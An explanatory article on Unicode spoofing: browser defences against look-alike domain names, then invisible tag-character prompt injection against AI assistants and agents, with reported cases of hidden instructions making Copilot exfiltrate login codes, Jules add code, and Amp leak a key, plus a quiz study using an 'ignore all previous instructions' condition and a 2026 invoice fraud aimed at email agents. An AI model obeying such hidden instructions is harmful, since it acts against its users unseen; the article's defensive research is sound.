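Comparing domain names with the user's own sites covers some of the sites missing from a list of popular domains. A customer of a small local bank gets a warning about its look-alikes. Other people don't, but they have no account there to lose. In Mozilla's *IDN spoofing with combining marks (especially i,j,l)*, a developer considered a similar check for Firefox that would compare names with the user's browsing history. The developer made the same point about people who don't use a site, but noted that the check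 would fail for anyone who clears their history every time they close the browser, and that it might slow page loading.

An agent that starts each task in a fresh browser has no recently used sites, so Chrome can compare a domain name only with those of the top 500 sites.

The warning can also appear on legitimate sites. Companies often buy look-alikes of their own names to keep them from fraudsters, a practice Google calls defensive registration. If a company owns both example.com and éxample.com, and a customer has used only the first, Chrome may block the second. The company can avoid this by redirecting the accented name to the main one, which Chrome treats as safe. The web server has to send the redirect, with a 301 or 302 status code, because Chrome ignores redirects written into the page. A site that also needs to move visitors from HTTP to HTTPS should do both in a single step.

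A fraudster could also redirect visitors from a look-alike site to the real one, but would gain little because the visitors would then enter their passwords on the real one.

### Why a password manager is harder to fool

A password manager stores each password with the domain it belongs to. When a login page opens, the manager compares the page's domain with the stored one, character by character, and offers the password only if they are identical. A Cyrillic а therefore doesn't match a Latin a, even in fonts where they look the same.

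Chrome's display rules are meant to detect whether a name looks enough like another to deceive someone, which is harder than checking for an exact match. It requires a table of look-alikes, a list of likely targets and a judgement about which legitimate names to treat as suspect. Exact matching needs only the name the user has saved, so it works as well for a village bank as for PayPal, and it rejects even look-alikes that nobody has catalogued.

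A password manager gives this protection only if the user has already saved the password on the real site, so it does not help someone opening a new account or entering a card number for the first time. Users can also copy the password from the manager and paste it into the fake page, which is tempting because managers sometimes fail to fill in passwords on genuine sites too. Punycoder's *IDN homograph attack* advises users to check the manager's matching settings and to find out why it has not offered a password before bypassing it.

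### Nine thousand test names

*Assessing Browser-level Defense against IDN-based Phishing* (Hu, Jan and colleagues, 2021) is the most systematic test of browsers' display rules. It covers five desktop browsers (Chrome, Firefox, Safari, Edge and Internet Explorer) and the mobile versions of Chrome and Safari, in releases from January 2015 to April 2020. An automated tool gave each browser more than 9,000 test cases and recorded how it displayed them, so the researchers did not need to see the code. Every browser had weaknesses that an attacker could use.

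According to Punycoder, the study also included 1,855 registered look-alike names. The browsers differed greatly in how many they displayed in Punycode.

| Browser | Share in Punycode | Approximate number of names |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 64.1% | 1,190 |
| Safari | 9.7% | 180 |
| Firefox | 6.1% | 113 |

Safari's low figure is surprising, since it had displayed Zheng's fake apple.com in Punycode from the start. The figure is probably low because many of the registered names used accented Latin letters to imitate popular sites, which a rule about scripts cannot catch. Chrome can catch such names by comparing them with popular domains, but it still displayed more than a third of the registered names in Unicode.

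These percentages are for browsers that few people still use. Edge adopted Chrome's rules when Microsoft rebuilt it on Chromium in 2020, and Microsoft has since retired Internet Explorer. Firefox has added several checks, including the one for all-Cyrillic names.

Hu and colleagues also found that the rules did not always become stricter. Chrome displayed some look-alikes in Punycode and later went back to Unicode. According to Punycoder, Google makes such reversals to avoid disrupting legitimate names. Exempting .ru from the whole-script check also loosened the rules. That was reasonable, but tests run before such a change overstate how well Chrome guards against look-alikes after it.

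In the study's user test, the look-alikes that got past the browsers were still highly deceptive, so closing the gaps matters more than it would if the browsers let through only clumsy imitations.

There is also some evidence that people come across such names. Punycoder cites a study of 32 days of DNS traffic, published in November 2022 by Akamai, a company that delivers web content. Akamai found that 29,071 devices had looked up at least one of 6,670 look-alike names, compared with none in the nine days at the University of Washington. Most devices made only two to five queries, which Akamai took to suggest accidental visits through phishing links. However, a DNS query doesn't prove that anyone saw the page, since security software also looks up the links it inspects.

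### What Mozilla would not block

One of the researchers, wanggang1107, reported some of the accented look-alikes to Mozilla in *IDN homograph spoofing by mixing latin with accented latin extended glyphs*. The researcher asked why neither Firefox nor Chrome displayed these names in Punycode, and suggested that the names mixed scripts.

Mozilla's developers answered that they did not. The Latin script has far more than 26 letters, and nearly every one is used in some language. One of the listed names contained the dotless ı, a separate letter in Turkish, and blocking it would have discriminated against many Turkish words and names. "It's the World Wide Web, not the English Web", one developer wrote. Another thought a PayPal look-alike with an accent was no more convincing than imitations anyone could make in plain ASCII.

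The developers called Chrome's comparison with popular domains the best practical solution. They accepted that some look-alikes would still get through, but expected these to be almost useless to a phisher as long as they did not imitate banks or other widely used sites. The researcher agreed. The argument is sound for random phishing but weaker for an attack on one company's staff, because the company's login page may matter greatly to the attacker without being popular.

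According to a later report to Mozilla, Firefox used Unicode to display a version of apple.com with an accent on the first letter, while Chrome, Brave, Opera and Edge, which all use Chromium, displayed it in Punycode.

### One letter at a time

Browser makers change their rules so often that descriptions of the weaknesses soon go out of date. While Horesh (2020) was writing *Revised Homograph Attacks*, which explains how he got past several browsers' policies, Google updated Chrome's policy and he had to revise the steps. Many of the fixes deal with a single character. For example, DeBlasio (2018), in *Map U+0A24 to '3' in the list of IDN confusables*, added one letter of the Gurmukhi script, used for Punjabi, to Chrome's table of look-alike characters because it resembles a 3.

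Browsers took considerably longer to deal with the letter kra (ĸ), which looks like a small k and was used in Greenlandic until a 1973 spelling reform replaced it with q. Chromium's code for Chrome 64, released in early 2018, already converted it to a k before comparing a name with the popular domains. At Mozilla, Gerv preferred to raise the letter with the Unicode Consortium first, and doubted that look-alikes were "such an on-fire internet problem" that Firefox needed a separate fix in the meantime. Mozilla eventually treated the letter as a security vulnerability, with a number issued in 2019. WebKit, the engine behind Safari, made the change on 7 February 2026, three days after Christensen filed the request.

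The three browsers added the same letter to their lists over about eight years, and their fixes differ. Chrome's mapping affects a name only if the result matches a popular domain. WebKit's change displays every domain name containing the letter in Punycode, which is simpler and protects small sites too, but disadvantages anyone who wants a name in the old Greenlandic spelling.

Mozilla could in principle have saved work by copying all of Chrome's rules into Firefox. The chance came with Firefox 104, when matt.bugbounty reported in *Adopt chromium idn_spoof_checker rules* that the Japanese lengthening mark could pass for a hyphen or dash in front of a well-known name. A Mozilla developer replied that the greater danger was to companies whose real names contain a hyphen, such as Coca-Cola. Mozilla could not simply ban the mark, because it is valid in Japanese words. The developer had found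 Chrome's rule about neighbouring characters in its source code and considered it "a clever compromise".

Valentin Gosu then imported all of Chrome's test cases into Firefox, disabled the ones Firefox failed, and wrote a fix for the lengthening mark. His first attempt broke another test, and Mozilla withdrew the change from the test version of Firefox 109 because a Unicode library it relied on had caused problems elsewhere. The fix shipped in Firefox 110. The report's title had proposed adopting Chrome's rules, but Mozilla adopted only one of them. The disabled tests gave Mozilla a list of the remaining differences.

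Not everyone at Mozilla wanted the rest of Chrome's rules. In the discussion of extra dots and accents on i, j and l, a developer called Chrome's special treatment of a few combinations "a bit arbitrary". The criticism has some merit, because the combinations on Chrome's list are there largely because someone noticed and reported them, and new ones won't be added until someone reports them too.

### Imitations without a look-alike character

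A table of characters, however complete, covers only imitations that replace one character with another. Miao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BEYONDGLYPH*, investigated five other kinds:

- punctuation that resembles the structure of an address, such as the dots between labels
- ordinary ASCII letters that together look like a different letter
- invisible controls that change how the name appears
- right-to-left text that changes the visible order of the labels
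- misuse of the prefix that marks a Punycode label

Look-alike names made from combinations of ASCII letters worked in the latest versions of all 26 browsers tested, and those that rely on reordering labels worked in 21. Some mobile browsers hide the address bar, so their users would not see Punycode even if the browser switched to it.

The figure of 26 out of 26 should be read with care, because Miao and colleagues counted a browser as vulnerable if it opened the imitation without an explicit warning. A name in plain ASCII is not an IDN, so the thirteen steps don't apply to it, and a browser that warned about every pair of letters that looks like a single letter would interrupt people constantly. Chrome's full-page warning might still have caught some of these names, because the Unicode Consortium's table gives certain pairs of letters the same skeleton as the letter they resemble. Miao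 and colleagues do not list the names they tried, so it is hard to tell why the warning didn't catch any.

The findings about registration confirm Gerv's fear about cloud providers. Of 34 services that hand out subdomains, 29 did not check the labels at all. Registries and registrars blocked mixed scripts but not combinations of ASCII letters. Some invisible control characters got through, although the domain-name standard bans them.

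Browser rules also don't control how other apps handle links. Nine of the 12 social media apps in the same tests took users to the imitations without a warning. Punycoder cites a 2022 analysis by the security company Bitdefender, which found that Outlook, Word and Excel showed the Unicode form of a link when the user held the pointer over it, without checking for look-alikes. So a person could inspect a link in an e-mail, as security training recommends, and see nothing wrong with it.

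Miao and colleagues also tested 17 systems based on language models, 13 of which could retrieve web pages. All 13 fetched pages from the imitation addresses and used the content in their answers. The programs that fetch pages for a model usually have no address bar or warning page, so a user who asks for a summary may get a fraudster's content reworded by the assistant, without seeing where it came from. OpenAI, one of 17 vendors that acknowledged the findings, confirmed that the concern was relevant.

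This result does not show that the imitations deceived the models, because a system that opens any address it receives would have scored the same, as would one that read every code point correctly. Miao and colleagues therefore recommend checking addresses in the software that fetches pages instead of retraining the models. Displaying addresses in Punycode would not help there, since the display is meant for human readers, but the software could run the comparisons behind Chrome's full-page warning before it connects and refuse the page if it finds a match.

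## Invisible tag characters in AI assistants

Domain-name standards ban tag characters, but e-mails, documents, calendar entries and chat messages can contain them. Most software displays nothing when they appear outside a flag emoji. Since January 2024, security researchers have shown that some AI assistants read strings of these characters as ordinary words and sometimes act on them.

### A pasted text and a stolen e-mail

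The researcher Riley Goodside published the technique on Twitter on 11 January 2024, according to Cisco's *Understanding and Mitigating Unicode Tag Prompt Injection*. He demonstrated it with a simple text that also contained invisible instructions. When the text was in the chat, ChatGPT followed the instructions and called the image generator DALL-E to make a picture. The picture was harmless, but text a user could not see had made the assistant use a tool.

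A few days later, the security researcher Johann Rehberger discussed the discovery in *ASCII Smuggler Tool*, a post on Embrace The Red. He suspected that the models had come across tag characters in their training data. He pointed out that an assistant can also write them, so its reply may contain text the user does not see. People may then copy, forward or approve text without seeing all of it, which weakens the common safeguard of having a person approve what the assistant does. Rehberger advised developers to filter both the model's input and its output.

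OpenAI fixed the problem in ChatGPT, according to Embrace The Red's *New Important Instructions*, the slides for a talk Rehberger gave that year. He had also told Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, about it, but the slides describe the issue as "not (yet?) seen as a security risk" there.

On 17 January, six days after Goodside's post, Rehberger reported the same weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read its user's mail and documents. Microsoft closed the report the next day as low severity. Rehberger replied that the rating would be wrong if the characters formed part of a longer attack, and on 10 February he submitted such an attack. Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot* gives the full timeline.

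The attack started with an e-mail containing instructions. When Copilot processed the e-mail, it searched for other messages without asking the user and put what it found in a link as invisible characters. The link looked ordinary, but clicking it would send the hidden text to the attacker's server. Rehberger first did this with sales figures and later with one-time login codes. The invisible characters mainly hid the stolen data, and the instructions could be in plain view, so a filter that only looked for hidden instructions in incoming mail could have missed the attack.

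Microsoft opened an internal case on 13 February and in April asked for time until the end of May. In mid-May it was still working on a "comprehensive fix". By 2 July Rehberger's demonstration had stopped working, and he published his account on 24 August, 220 days after the first report. Microsoft had no objection to the text, but it did not answer when he asked what it had changed.

Rehberger had recommended that Copilot not interpret or display tag characters, not display clickable links, and not use tools automatically. From outside, he could observe only that the links were gone. Removing them would stop this attack even if Copilot still read hidden text, so the failure of his demonstration does not show whether Microsoft dealt with the tag characters.

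The low rating was defensible for the characters alone, because they cannot extract data. They became dangerous because Copilot could also search a mailbox and produce links.

### Coding agents

Google received its first report about invisible tag characters on 22 February 2024. According to Embrace The Red's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection*, Google accepted the problem as a valid bug and told the product team. Its models were not yet very good at reading the characters, but in 2025 Gemini 2.5 often followed instructions hidden in them. The weakness had become more serious because the model had improved, without any new technique from attackers.

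Rehberger demonstrated this on Jules, Google's coding agent. He gave it an issue (a written request for a change to a program) from GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. The issue contained a visible request for a harmless comment and a hidden request for an additional function. Jules drew up a plan, which the system approved automatically, then added the function and ran the program. Jules's interface did not display the hidden request either, but the extra function appeared in the plan, so a person who read it carefully could have stopped the attack.

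He reported this to Google in May 2025 and had heard of no fix when he published in August. When he wrote Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, Google had released Gemini 3 but had still not dealt with the characters in its models or its API, the interface through which other software uses them. Every application built on Gemini inherited the behaviour.

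Two companies that build on other firms' models responded faster. Rehberger got Amp, Sourcegraph's coding agent, to find a secret key on a developer's computer and send it out. He reported this on 14 June 2025, and Sourcegraph soon fixed it, apparently just by cleaning the input. Embrace The Red's *Amp Code* calls this "a simple and effective fix".

The other was Amazon Web Services (AWS), whose coding assistant Amazon Q Developer had over a million downloads. To report the problem, Rehberger wrote to an address on the project's GitHub page on 5 July, but AWS sent him to a reporting programme that did not yet cover its AI products. Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer for VS Code Vulnerable to Invisible Prompt Injection* says AWS declared the problem resolved as of 8 August and planned no public advisory.

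AWS did publish one two months later. *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) states that a version released on 17 July asks the user to confirm certain commands that the assistant could previously run by itself. It notes that invisible characters could sometimes obscure these commands, but does not mention removing the characters. Confirmation can still work, because a model that reads an invisible instruction may write the resulting command in visible text, as Jules did in its plan. It works less well if the user approves dozens of commands a day or if part of the command is invisible.

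### An invitation that Gemini misread

The argument reached the general press in October 2025, after Viktor Markopoulos, a researcher at the security company FireTail, found that a calendar invitation could contain different text for Gemini than the text its recipient saw. In *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, written under the name vict0ni, he describes an entry that appeared in the calendar as "Meeting", while Gemini told the recipient that the meeting was optional. He could also replace the description, the link to join and the organiser's details. Gemini read the invitation as soon as it arrived, even if the recipient had not accepted it.

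FireTail told Google on 18 September, according to BeyondMachines' *Cybersecurity Experts Warn of ASCII Smuggling Prompt Injection Vulnerability*. Google declined to act. In the words quoted by BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability*, it said that the attack "can only result in social engineering" and that a fix "would not make our users less prone to such attacks". (The quotation comes from FireTail's account of the exchange, not from a statement by Google. Tom's Guide's *Researcher finds security flaw in Gemini* likewise relies on another outlet for Google's position.)

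Social engineering means tricking a person rather than breaking into a machine. Google contrasted it with a technical security bug, according to Infopackets' *Google Dismisses 'ASCII Smuggling' Attack in Gemini*. Android Authority's *Google says it won't fix Gemini security flaw* (2025) took Google's reply to mean that the end user was responsible.

Google's description fits part of the calendar case. Gemini passes on a false organiser or a bad link, and nothing happens until a person believes it. An attacker can also put false details in an invitation in plain view, so removing tag characters would not stop fake invitations. But a recipient who can see the false details may doubt them. When the text is hidden, the calendar looks normal and the false details come from an assistant that the user has reason to trust.

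The description does not fit Jules, because the hidden text acted on the agent directly. Jules added the function and ran the program without anyone having to believe anything. The description is also hard to reconcile with Google's decision in February 2024 to accept the underlying behaviour as a bug. Perhaps different teams handled the two reports, or Google judged the calendar report by its consequences and the earlier one by its cause.

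Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks* describes other defences that Google uses. One system blocks, filters or allows a request depending on how many of the files or e-mails involved look suspect. Further steps reconsider the response and remove suspicious links. These measures have an advantage over a filter for one block of characters because they apply to prompt injection however it arrives, but they evidently did not stop the invitations that Markopoulos tested.

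FireTail also tried the characters on five other assistants. Two followed the hidden instructions, while ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude resisted. That same summer, Rehberger found that Amazon Q, which used Claude models, did follow hidden text. The results may differ because FireTail and Rehberger tested different products. A chat application may clean its input before it reaches the model, while a coding agent built on the same model may not. Rehberger also found that the latest Claude models sometimes refused, so one attempt can succeed where another fails.

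### Whose job it is

Rehberger holds application developers responsible for dealing with invisible tag characters wherever the model's maker has not. As far as he knew in August 2025, OpenAI was the only maker that had dealt with them in its models or API, although he had told all the major makers about the problem, most of them more than 16 months earlier. To his knowledge, Anthropic did not intend to address it.

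A fix by the model's maker has the widest effect. Sourcegraph and AWS each had to hear about the problem, understand it and release an update, while a smaller developer may never have heard of tag characters. If the maker removes these characters before the text reaches the model, every application benefits, including those that are no longer updated. The drawback seems small, since removal mainly breaks a few regional flag emoji. A maker might still hesitate to alter its customers' text without telling them, because some may want the model to inspect files for this kind of hidden content.

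The application's developer knows more, including which text came from a stranger and which parts of it the user saw, and also decides which tools the model can use. In the Copilot attack, the application searched the mailbox and displayed the link. An API that stripped tag characters would not have removed either ability, and the same attack could have begun with a visible instruction.

An AWS bulletin recommends that customers choose their own security controls under "shared responsibility models". *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling*, which AWS security engineers wrote for application developers, is firmer and calls protective measures fundamental "rather than optional additions".

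Some companies have left users to deal with invisible text. PromptRiskDB, a database of attacks on AI systems, records two responses to a report about such text in rules files, which instruct coding assistants and which programmers often copy from one another. Cursor, the maker of an AI code editor, considered the risk its users' responsibility. GitHub began displaying a warning on its site when a file contains hidden Unicode text. This also leaves the decision to users, but it alerts them to the hidden text.

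Without such a warning, it is unreasonable to hold users responsible, because a programmer can read an entire rules file and see nothing wrong with it. Mozilla said for years that registries should deal with all-Cyrillic imitations, but registries, unlike these users, can at least inspect every name they sell.

Embrace The Red's *Scary Agent Skills*, from February 2026, tests how well careful reading protects a user. A skill is a folder of written instructions that gives an agent a new ability, and people download skills made by others. Rehberger copied a genuine skill about security practices from OpenAI's collection and added an invisible instruction, so anyone reviewing the file on screen would have approved it. An agent using a Claude model followed the instruction and ran a command. Rehberger had set the agent to run such commands without asking.

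When Rehberger repeated the test on 10 February, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, consistently detected the invisible characters and refused. Anthropic seemed to have changed something within the previous week, but he could not tell whether the change was deliberate. claude.ai did not yet have the same protection for skills, so a developer relying on the model alone could not have known which behaviour to expect.

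He also scanned two public collections of skills for invisible characters and found ordinary emojis and a few test cases for security scanners, but nothing that looked like a hidden instruction. Other people had found plenty of malware in skills, so attackers were interested in them but apparently did not need invisible text. Gerv made the same observation about phishing in 2017. This is a reason not to exaggerate the present danger, but removing the characters is still worthwhile because it is so easy.

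### A quiz with two answers

Demonstrations show that an attack can work, but not how often. In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) used trivia questions to measure how often such attacks succeed. The title refers to reversing the roles in an ordinary CAPTCHA, a puzzle that people can solve and machines supposedly cannot.

Graves wrote 30 questions and inserted into each an invisible instruction to reply with a particular wrong answer. A model that gave only that answer had evidently read the instruction and obeyed it. The instructions were harmless, so the test measured whether models follow invisible text, not whether they would follow harmful instructions hidden in the same way.

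He used two families of invisible characters and varied how much the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model, revealed about them:

1. It did not mention hidden text.
2. It said that certain code points were present and contained a hidden instruction, but did not explain how to read them.
3. It explained in full how to decode them.
4. It gave the same full explanation, and the hidden text also told the model to ignore all previous instructions.

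Each question had nine versions, one for each combination of the two families and four conditions, plus a control without hidden text. Graves gave them to five models, with and without a tool for running code, and usually repeated each one three times, producing 8,308 outputs. The table gives the share of questions containing hidden text to which the model gave only the hidden answer, combining both families and all four conditions.

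| Model | Without code execution | With code execution |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |

Code execution helps because a model can write a short program to decode the characters instead of having to recognise them. Graves calls it the most important factor. (A ranking later in the paper gives lower figures, such as 47.4 per cent for Sonnet, and labels them as results with tools. They are close to the averages of the two columns above, so they probably combine both settings.)

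The high figures depend on the hints. When the system prompt did not mention hidden text, no model gave the hidden answer in more than 1.1 per cent of cases without code execution, and the rates with code execution ranged from 0 to 11 per cent. Three of the four conditions included a hint, and these account for nearly everything in the right-hand column. If all four conditions had the same number of trials, Sonnet must have given the hidden answer in more than 90 per cent of the hinted cases to reach 71.2 per cent overall.

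The models did not clearly do anything wrong in those cases. The system prompt comes from the operator, whom the model is supposed to obey, and an operator who explains how to decode a hidden message might well want the model to act on it. Graves treats the hinted results as a measure of what the models can decode, and the unhinted results as a measure of how susceptible they are on their own.

The figures that apply to a real attack depend on what the attacker controls. Someone who can only edit a web page or send an e-mail cannot add an explanation to the system prompt, so the unhinted figures fit that case better. Graves also considers an attacker who supplies part of the agent's setup, such as the description of a tool. A skill would be another example, because its name and description go into the system prompt. Rehberger found with both Amp and Amazon Q that the visible wording around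 a hidden instruction affected how reliably the agent followed it. An attacker who controls only a document may therefore succeed somewhat more often than the unhinted figures suggest, but a reader might notice the visible wording.

Even the low rates are more worrying for an agent than for a quiz, because if thousands of agents read the same page, an instruction that works one time in a hundred will still work on dozens of them. The rates are also imprecise. Each condition had about 90 trials, so 1.1 per cent is a single answer and 11 per cent is about ten. By the rule of thumb used earlier for the University of Washington's traffic, zero successes in 90 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent.

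The grading probably missed some successful attacks. It did not count outputs that contained both answers, even though an attacker would want an agent to do its user's task as well as the attacker's. The grading program also had trouble with long replies. One model's score on the control questions, which contained no hidden text, fell from 82 to 62 per cent when it had tools, which Graves attributes to wordy answers that the program failed to match.

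His comparison of polite and aggressive wording is less reliable. Two models followed the hidden text less often when it included a command to ignore previous instructions, and three followed it more often, though one of those three differences was not statistically significant. However, the aggressive version appeared only alongside a full explanation, while the results for the polite version include all the trials without a hint. Those trials lower the polite version's score, so the three increases may come entirely from the hints, and the two decreases are, if anything, larger than they look.

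Newer models have replaced all five, so the exact percentages are mainly of historical interest. The study also did not test open-weight models or longer conversations. The trend Rehberger described in Gemini suggests that later models may read hidden text better. Whether they obey it depends on their training and on what the surrounding software removes.

Susceptibility to the two families of characters differed by provider, so a developer who tests only one family on one provider's model may wrongly conclude that an application is safe. Graves suspects that tokenizers or training data cause the difference, but he did not examine either. A developer who switches to another provider's model would have to repeat the tests.

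FireTail's *Peek a Boo Emoji Smuggling and Modern LLMs* (2026) offers some evidence from finished products. In January the company tested six assistants with another family of invisible characters. Two followed the hidden text, one of them only on the second attempt. FireTail considers this problem less widespread than the earlier one and compares the situation to whack-a-mole. The company sells software that records and inspects what reaches a model, so it has an interest in saying that model makers' own protections are not enough. But its result agrees with Graves's, and a filter that removes only tag characters would have let this text through.

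## The 2026 phishing campaign and the filtering of invisible characters

Most of what researchers knew about invisible tag characters came from their own demonstrations until Microsoft searched for them in real e-mail. The company was looking for hidden instructions to AI assistants as part of its work on Defender for Office 365, a mail filter for organisations. *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion* (Kochavi and Wolstencroft, 2026) describes the results.

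### A search that found flags

The first version of the search rule matched every message that contained a tag character, including legitimate messages with the flag emoji of England, Scotland or Wales. After the researchers excluded these flags, most of the remaining matches were also harmless. They came from other companies' mail filters, from mailbox providers, and from security researchers forwarding or testing messages with tag characters.

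Security Arsenal (2026), a security company's blog, claims that tag characters have "essentially zero legitimate use in email". This is slightly too strong, since the three flags were common enough to spoil Microsoft's first rule. But an exception for flags has to be narrow, because a rule that exempts a whole message for containing a Welsh flag will miss any other tag characters in it.

On 8 February 2026 the narrowed rule matched about 21,000 messages. The next day it matched more than 1.3 million. The 8th was a Sunday, when people send less business mail, but the caption to Microsoft's chart puts the whole preceding week in the low thousands, so the weekend cannot explain the jump. (The caption does not fit the figure of 21,000 either. The increase was at least sixtyfold whichever is right.)

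For the first few weeks, the rule matched between 1 million and 2.37 million messages each weekday, peaking on 26 February. The weekday figure had fallen about 80 per cent by late March and dropped sharply again after Friday 15 May. The messages almost stopped at weekends, which Microsoft considers typical of scheduled bulk mailing.

### Words that filters could not find

The researchers then read a sample of the e-mails, which offered business loans and lines of credit. They were surprised to find no instructions to an AI. Instead, the sender had put a single invisible tag character in the middle of words such as "funding".

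A filter that searches for the exact word "funding" will miss it if an invisible character sits between the letters. The character can also confuse a machine-learning filter that has learned that the token for "funding" often appears in spam, because the tokenizer may instead produce two fragments of the word and an unusual token that the filter has rarely encountered.

In the attack on Jules, a model read words that the user could not see, whereas in the phishing campaign the recipient read a word that the filter might miss. Both attacks depend on a difference between the stored text and the displayed text, so a program can defeat both by removing tag characters before it does anything else.

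Spammers have split words in this way for years, usually with other characters. Kopriva (2025), in *A phishing with invisible characters in the subject line*, analysed a message full of soft hyphens, which are invisible unless a word breaks at the end of a line. Ullrich (2025) noted in a podcast that the trick was already common in the body of phishing e-mails but new in the subject line. The February campaign was new in its use of tag characters and its scale. Microsoft suggests that research on AI security had made these characters famous. That is plausible, though the sender may have tried them only because filters could now handle the older ones.

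### Rarity as a warning sign

Microsoft's filter caught over 99 per cent of the messages through checks that did not depend on noticing the tag characters, such as whether the senders and links had a bad reputation or the message imitated a known brand. One of Microsoft's checks reads a picture of the message, in which the tag characters do not appear.

The remainder, just under 1 per cent, would still be more than 20,000 messages on the busiest day. The percentage comes from a company describing its own product and does not cover other filters. The sender kept using the characters for fourteen working weeks, perhaps because they worked elsewhere or because adding them took no effort.

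Microsoft sees an opportunity for defenders here, because ordinary mail hardly ever contains tag characters, so a trick meant to make a message look harmless makes it conspicuous. But before 9 February, a filter that blocked every match would mostly have blocked forwarded mail and researchers' tests. During the campaign, about 96 per cent of the matches came from senders with finance-themed names. A match went from weak to strong evidence of an attack from one week to the next, and Microsoft could tell the difference only by looking at who had sent the messages and what they offered.

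The signal was also temporary. The security company Fortra documented the campaign before it began using tag characters, and the campaign continued after it dropped them. A filter that relied on tag characters would have caught the messages for about three months and missed those sent before and after.

Other signals had different weaknesses:

- **Sender names.** On 9 February the campaign used 148 finance-themed domains. The busiest sent 30,442 messages, roughly 2 per cent of the day's total, so blocking domains one at a time would have achieved little. The names did follow a pattern, however. The 20 busiest used only 28 different words, in changing combinations.
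- **Sending service.** The messages went out through ActiveCampaign, a legitimate marketing platform, and about 92 per cent came from a single block of internet addresses. Honest newsletters use the same block, so a filter cannot simply refuse everything from it.

Microsoft therefore recommends looking for tag characters together with the pattern of names, and using the sending service only as supporting evidence.

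ActiveCampaign told Microsoft that its checks give the same result for a message with or without invisible characters, and that they treat heavy use of these characters as suspicious. A good filter should give the same result in both cases, but this only helps if the result for the plain message is right. On many days, the platform had delivered more than a million of the campaign's messages.

Attackers have also tried to mislead mail filters with visible characters. In May 2026, the e-mail security company Sublime Security described a message whose sender had copied text from a harmless newsletter into a part the recipient would not notice, hoping that an AI-based filter would judge the whole message harmless. Sublime flagged it anyway, for reasons including its urgent wording, suspicious links and unfamiliar sender. "We did not see it work", a Sublime employee told IT Brew about the tactic,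 though he could imagine a case in which it would.

### The invoice fraud of October 2026

On 22 October 2026, Sublime Security observed a fraud that contained a hidden instruction to AI. The company's own account, *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools*, is dated 26 October, and Trent (2026) describes the fraud in detail in *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*.

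The visible text of the e-mails was an ordinary invoice fraud. They mostly went to financial controllers and appeared to come from a founder or chief executive of the recipient's company. They asked for payment of an invoice for about $88,000 from a cybersecurity company, which the fraudsters were also impersonating. They included an invented exchange of earlier messages, to make the request look like part of a conversation, and mentioned a 10 per cent discount that was about to expire. Microsoft (2026) had described a similar fraud in September, in which more than a million e-mails in the names of chief executives asked for nearly $50,000.

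The new part was a sentence written in invisible tag characters, in a section of the e-mail that the layout also hid. The sentence was an instruction for an agent to forward the message and its PDF attachment, unchanged, to an address at the target's company that seemed to belong to accounts payable.

This attack required much less of the agent than Rehberger's attack on Copilot, which stole login codes. The agent would not have paid anything or sent any data to a stranger. But if the attack had worked in the controller's mailbox, accounts payable would have received the invoice from a colleague with authority over payments. A rule that stops an agent from emailing anyone outside the company would not have prevented this.

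Trent does not report that any agent obeyed. When Sublime tried the message on several models, some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in a summary, and some recognised the injection and recommended reporting the e-mail. None of these responses amounts to forwarding the invoice, but a model that repeats the hidden text in its summary has read it, and the test does not show what that model would do with permission to send mail.

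Sublime detected the campaign from several signs, including the tag characters, the hidden section of the page, the request for money from a first-time sender and the made-up conversation. As with the loan e-mails, most of these signs would have remained if the sender had left out the tag characters.

That same month, the security company Barracuda also found phishing e-mails designed to manipulate both people and AI assistants, according to *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026). Rehberger had searched two collections of agent skills for hidden instructions in February and found none. By October, criminals were evidently experimenting with hidden instructions, at least in e-mail.

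Trent expects the method to spread as organisations let agents act on mail, and compares it with fraudulent QR codes and calendar invitations, which other attackers copied once they proved profitable. Nobody has yet shown that hidden instructions in invoices are profitable, but adding the extra sentence takes the fraudster almost no effort, and the visible invoice can still deceive the controller if no agent reads it.

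### Removing the characters

Microsoft mainly advises cleaning text before checking it and before an AI assistant reads it. Trent recommends removing tag characters, zero-width characters and variation selectors. The drawbacks of removal vary by kind of character.

| Characters removed | Possible damage |
|---|---|
| Tag characters | The flags of England, Scotland and Wales turn into plain black flags |
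| Zero-width joiner and non-joiner | Some words in Persian and Indic scripts change or look misspelled, and combined emojis come apart |
| Variation selectors | A colour emoji may turn into a plain symbol |

Removing tag characters is easy to justify. AWS accepts the loss of the flag emojis because few emojis and hardly any business uses are affected. Removing the joiners is harder to justify because several languages need them for correct spelling. An assistant that summarises a Persian e-mail can probably work out a misspelled word from the context. The damage is worse when an agent writes the text back, for example when a coding agent opens a file of Persian translations, receives a cleaned version and saves it over the original.

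A developer whose users write in these languages could keep a joiner where the spelling rules allow one and remove it elsewhere, as the domain-name standard does. Filtering only the tag block would be a mistake, since FireTail's tests in January showed that some assistants follow text hidden in other invisible characters.

Even removing tag characters can create new ones. The programming language Java stores each tag character as a pair of numbers called surrogates, neither of which means anything by itself. AWS examined a function, often recommended online, that goes through the text once and deletes every complete pair. If a pair sits between two stray halves, deleting it brings the halves together to form a new tag character. Similarly, deleting "ab" once from "aabb" leaves "ab".

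The recommended function also fails to remove the first and last code points of the tag block. AWS corrects this flaw without mentioning it.

AWS's replacement repeats the cleaning until nothing changes. It also deletes stray halves of characters, because some models can put them back together. The Java version wrongly deletes some complete characters too, because it checks only the last four digits of a code point, and these characters end in the same digits as stray halves. They include every symbol of Sutton SignWriting, a script for sign languages, and about 2,000 rare Chinese characters. The Python version checks the whole code point and keeps these characters.

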